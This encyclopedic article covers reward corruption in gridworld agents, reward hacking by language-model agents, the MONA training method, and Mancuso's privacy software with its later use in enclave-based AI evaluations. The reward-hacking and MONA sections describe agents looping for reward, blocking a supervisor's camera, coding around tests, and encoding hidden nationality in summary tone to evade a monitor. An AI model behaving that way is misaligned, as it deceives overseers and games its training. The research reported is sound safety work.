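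In Corners, as with the shower, more visits would not help, because all the wrong rewards come from the same two cells. An agent that sampled every cell equally often would get a wrong reward only 8 per cent of the time, which could be mistaken for a small ε.

### Reward hacking in language-model agents

The grids from the 2019 paper belong to *safe_grid_gym*, a software package that gives DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds a standard interface and adds some toy environments. The DeepMind suite consists of small test worlds, some of which have both a reward the agent observes and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. More recent work on faulty rewards often uses language model agents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the suite into text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

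They first tested four models without training on the tasks. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but did not mention the goal. In Tomato Watering, an agent can make every plant look watered without watering it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 there and a hidden reward of 3.41.

High hidden scores could also mislead. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

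Boat Race is a grid version of the CoastRunners problem, with a reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off, while the Qwen3 thinking model completed laps. An unclear task explains part of the failure. When Çağatan and Zhao told a non-thinking version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that the thinking model scored without that instruction.

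They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both measures and showed no comparable gap. In Boat Race, the two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have given about 50.

Several changes to the training failed to fix this kind of problem:

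- Giving credit for individual steps, rather than whole episodes, led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt to explore delayed the unsafe shortcut in another task, Absent Supervisor, but did not prevent it.
- Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the failures, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

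Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to too little exploration. The models are competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, and they settle on it before trying anything better. The difficulty in Boat Race differs from the one in Corners. The Qwen3 thinking model's laps earned an observed reward of 24.07, slightly more than the trained models got from their loop, and the maximum is about 50. A model that explored further would have had a reason to abandon the loop even without knowing the hidden reward.

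The spiky method would not find the fault in Boat Race. Entering an arrow tile earns the same reward on a proper lap as in the loop, so the fault lies in the repetition and not in any single tile's reward. *safe_grid_gym* includes a version of Boat Race in which each state contains the last two boards, but the move onto the tile still looks the same in both cases.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. If distance is the number of steps on the grid, the shortcut tile's reward differs sharply from its neighbours' rewards only when the penalty applies. The method could therefore mark the correct reward as corrupt and accept the corrupt one.

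### Removing the incentive to plan a hack

David Lindner, one of Mancuso's co-authors, later worked on MONA, an approach that does not require anyone to identify the wrong rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a core contributor. Its senior author is Rohin Shah, who had commented on the 2019 paper. Lindner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to *David Lindner*, his profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

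MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected to follow. MONA chooses it for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces only the steps that look sensible to the overseer.

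In the Camera Dropbox grid, an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent can push one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead learns to do this. But blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so a MONA agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

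Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models. In one task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not prevent this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

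MONA does not prevent a hack that takes a single step. In a programming task, for example, a model can write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. Similarly, an agent standing next to a corrupt corner gets the false reward of 11 on its next move. MONA removes the incentive to approach the corner from further away, but only if the overseer does not approve of going there.

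The overseer must judge the agent's actions without using their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. MONA also limits performance, because the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but offered it as preparation for much more capable ones.

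Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval supplied by a trained classifier. In the original project's published data, agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA with ideal approval. Heath's best agent with learned approval did not hack either, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with ideal approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents may have had too little training to learn the task or discover the hack.

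## Mancuso's privacy software and later links to AI safety

Most of Mancuso's known work is about privacy rather than reward corruption. It concerns how to run a machine-learning model when the data owner, the model owner and the computer operators do not want to show each other what they hold.

Mancuso started as a data scientist and contributed to bioinformatics research at the Cleveland Clinic, according to PyCon. O'Reilly's October 2019 conference biography credits this work with showing that machine learning could virtually eliminate malpractice caused by contaminated blood samples, but cites no publication for this large claim. The biography also describes Mancuso as the founder of Cleveland AI and a member of both the AI Village at the hacking conference DEF CON and the community around OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft.

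By then Mancuso was a research scientist at Dropout Labs, which Gavin Uhma had founded in 2018. The company later changed its name to Cape Privacy. When VentureBeat reported the change, the company had 14 employees and had just raised $2.95 million, on top of $2.11 million in seed money from 2018. In 2023 Mancuso was still there as a research engineer, and spoke at PyCon about data security and ChatGPT. No known public source gives a later role.

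TF Encrypted has the clearest published link to Mancuso of the three libraries that PyCon names, because he co-wrote the paper that introduced it. Moose is a later framework for encrypted computation across several machines.

### Multiplying numbers that no server can read

Dahl, Mancuso and colleagues posted *Private Machine Learning in TensorFlow using Secure Computation* in October 2018, the month of the AI Safety Camp. The paper describes a way to add secure multi-party computation to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. This technique lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. For example, a hospital could get a prediction from a company's model without revealing the patient's scan or learning the model's weights.

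The method works on whole numbers, so the software first multiplies every value by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, 1.5 becomes 150 and 2.25 becomes 225. Their product, 33,750, contains the factor twice, so the servers have to divide by 100 after multiplying. TF Encrypted has one way of dividing that takes an extra round of messages and a faster one that occasionally fails.

The owner of each number then splits it into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. The shares add up to the original number modulo some large number, called the modulus, so the sum wraps around to zero when it reaches the modulus. If the modulus is 100, the shares of 7 could be 60 and 47, because 107 wraps around to 7. Either share alone is equally compatible with every number from 0 to 99. With 64-bit integers the modulus is 2⁶⁴.

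To add two secret numbers, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because it requires combining shares held by different servers. To make this possible, a third server, which never receives the data, generates two random masks, a and b, and sends the other two servers shares of a, b and the product ab.

Suppose the servers have to multiply x = 7 by y = 5, and the masks are a = 3 and b = 2. The two main servers exchange just enough to work out x − a = 4 and y − b = 3, which is all they learn. The product follows from

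xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + a(y − b) + ab,

which here is 12 + 8 + 9 + 6 = 35. Neither server knows a, b or ab, but each can do the calculation on its shares of them:

| | Server 0 | Server 1 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a | 90 | 13 | 3 |
| Share of b | 55 | 47 | 2 |
| Share of ab | 38 | 68 | 6 |
| Share of xy | 28 | 7 | 35 |

Server 0 computes 4 × 55 + 3 × 90 + 38 = 528, which wraps around to 28. Server 1 does the same with its own shares and adds the 12, giving 4 × 47 + 3 × 13 + 68 + 12 = 307, which wraps around to 7. Whoever is entitled to the answer collects both shares and adds them.

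The wrap-around is needed for secrecy. In ordinary arithmetic with non-negative masks, a difference of 4 would show that x is at least 4. Modulo 100, every mask is equally likely, so x could still be any number from 0 to 99.

A neural network also contains steps that are not additions or multiplications. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In their tests, Dahl and colleagues replaced it with polynomials that approximate it between −3 and 3.

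The secrecy depends on all three servers following the protocol and no two of them combining their data. If the two main servers cooperate, they can add 60 and 47 to recover the 7. The third server could also recover it with the help of either main server, by adding its mask of 3 to the difference of 4. A server that deviates from the protocol can also change the answer. For example, if Server 1 adds 10 to its final share, the result becomes 45, and this version of the protocol has no check to catch this. The servers therefore need operators who have good reason not to collude or cheat.

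### Speed and accuracy

Dahl and colleagues tested three small networks on handwritten digits, keeping both the images and the model weights private. The times in the table are averages over 100 predictions.

| Network | Time, 64-bit | Time, 100-bit | Accuracy, ordinary TensorFlow | Accuracy, 64-bit | Accuracy, 100-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 ms | 138 ms | 97.35% | 97.18% | 97.26% |
| B | 126 ms | 189 ms | 99.26% | 99.00% | 98.93% |
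| C | 124 ms | 211 ms | 99.44% | 99.41% | 98.54% |

With 64-bit integers, adding privacy lowered accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points. The 100-bit version stores numbers more precisely, but it lost 0.9 points on Network C, and the paper does not explain why. Processing images in batches greatly reduced the time per image, with Network C taking 541 ms for 100 images, or about 5 ms each.

These 2018 results are for very small models, and all the servers were in the same Google Cloud region. The protocol sends many messages, so the distance between servers can matter more than computing power. A later paper that Mancuso co-wrote measured the effect of this distance.

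In *Privacy-preserving collaborative machine learning on genomic data using TensorFlow*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2020) used TF Encrypted to train a model as well as run one. Most of them worked at Alibaba, while Dahl and Mancuso were at Dropout Labs. The team entered a track of the 2019 iDASH secure genome analysis competition that required training a classifier on tumour data without any participant seeing another's records. The harder of the two datasets had only 225 samples, with 12,634 features each.

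They used a different protocol, ABY3, which splits each number into three shares and gives each of three servers two of them. Multiplying two numbers split this way produces nine smaller products. Each server can compute three of them from its own shares, so no one needs to supply masks for each multiplication. But any two servers together hold all three shares, so they can still break the secrecy by colluding.

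Keeping the data secret complicated some routine steps, such as balancing the classes. The harder dataset had 142 positive samples and 83 negative ones. Researchers usually correct such an imbalance by duplicating or dropping samples, but the servers could not do that because the labels were secret. Hong and colleagues gave each sample a weight of (C₁ − C₀) × y + C₀, where y is its secret label, 0 or 1, and C₀ and C₁ are the weights for the two classes. The servers can compute this using only addition and multiplication, without seeing the label. On the full dataset, C₀ would be about 1.36 and C₁ about 0.79.

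The entry tied with two others for first place among nine teams. It had the highest accuracy, 68 to 70 per cent, and the second-fastest training, with 560 steps in about 20 seconds on a local network. In the team's own tests, one configuration ran 496 steps per second locally but only 2.09 on a simulated long-distance connection with a round trip of 50 ms. Hospitals in different cities would have to train at the slower speed, at which 560 steps would take about four and a half minutes.

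### What became of TF Encrypted

TF Encrypted became a community project in May 2019. In *Growing TF Encrypted*, Dahl (2019) wrote that the technology was mature enough for some real problems but that users could not yet treat it as a black box. He planned a simpler interface and ready-made models. He also planned tests on larger networks, since most research on encrypted deep learning had used networks with only a few layers.

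Three years later, the software was still labelled experimental and not intended for production use, according to notes from a June 2022 copy of the code reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *A Framework for Encrypted Machine Learning in TensorFlow*. The developers had postponed dealing with some practical security issues, and parts of TensorFlow's networking were not well protected against malicious users. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) still includes TF Encrypted among the tools in the field, though that does not show that anyone is actively developing it.

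### The safety record after 2019

O'Reilly's biography of Mancuso lists three safety and security topics he had worked on by October 2019: safe reinforcement learning, "secure and verifiable agent auditing", and the robustness of neural networks. The paper on spiky corruption accounts for the first. No known publication describes the auditing work.

No later alignment paper or forum post by Mancuso is known. *safe grid agents*, a related library for training agents on grids like those in the 2019 paper, was last updated on 12 May 2019, according to GitHub's *Training (hopefully) safe agents in gridworlds*. Mancuso may have done more safety work without publishing it.

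### PySyft and outside scrutiny of AI

PySyft has since become a tool for letting outsiders examine AI systems. Mancuso did not co-write the papers on this use, and his early contributions to the library don't justify crediting him with it. OpenMined says that more than 400 people have contributed and that it has redeveloped the software over the years.

Beers and Toner (2025) describe the basic procedure in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. A researcher sends a system's owner a question written as code. If the owner approves, the code runs on the private data and the researcher receives only the answer. In 2023, outside researchers used PySyft to study the French video platform Dailymotion. They wrote their code using invented sample data, and Dailymotion then ran it on real records of which videos its algorithm had recommended. The researchers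 found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

A safety test of a language model is harder to arrange because the company wants to protect its model's weights and the evaluator wants to hide the test questions, partly so that the company cannot train on them. The recent PySyft trials use secure enclaves instead of the secret shares used in TF Encrypted. An enclave is a processor that encrypts its memory with a key the computer's operator cannot read. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so both sides can check the software before they send anything.

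This is much faster, with a slowdown of less than 5 per cent, but the data is no longer split between servers. Its secrecy therefore depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding, and on the software inside the enclave being sound.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, reported a first trial in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used public stand-ins for the secret material, the old model GPT-2 and five rows from a set of biology questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes. People spent most of that time reviewing and approving the code, and the computer's part took 71 seconds.

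The first trial with real secrets came in 2026, when AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. *Double Blind Evals* describes the set-up but does not give the model's scores.

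Each side also had code it wanted to hide, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. The proposed solution lets each party black out parts of its code, while the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then accept the code without reading all of it.

This did not fully work for Gemini. The model relies on Google's own functions, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of the operating system to check it.

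*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were hiding the prompts from. The protection was stronger than a promise not to keep records, but an independent cloud provider and code that AVERI could check in full would have made it stronger.

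Even a perfect enclave would leave some gaps. Beers and Toner note that the owner could refuse any question in the deployments up to early 2025, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research. They also list protections that OpenMined had not yet built, including ways to stop a company from deleting records before an audit or submitting a different model from the one it releases.
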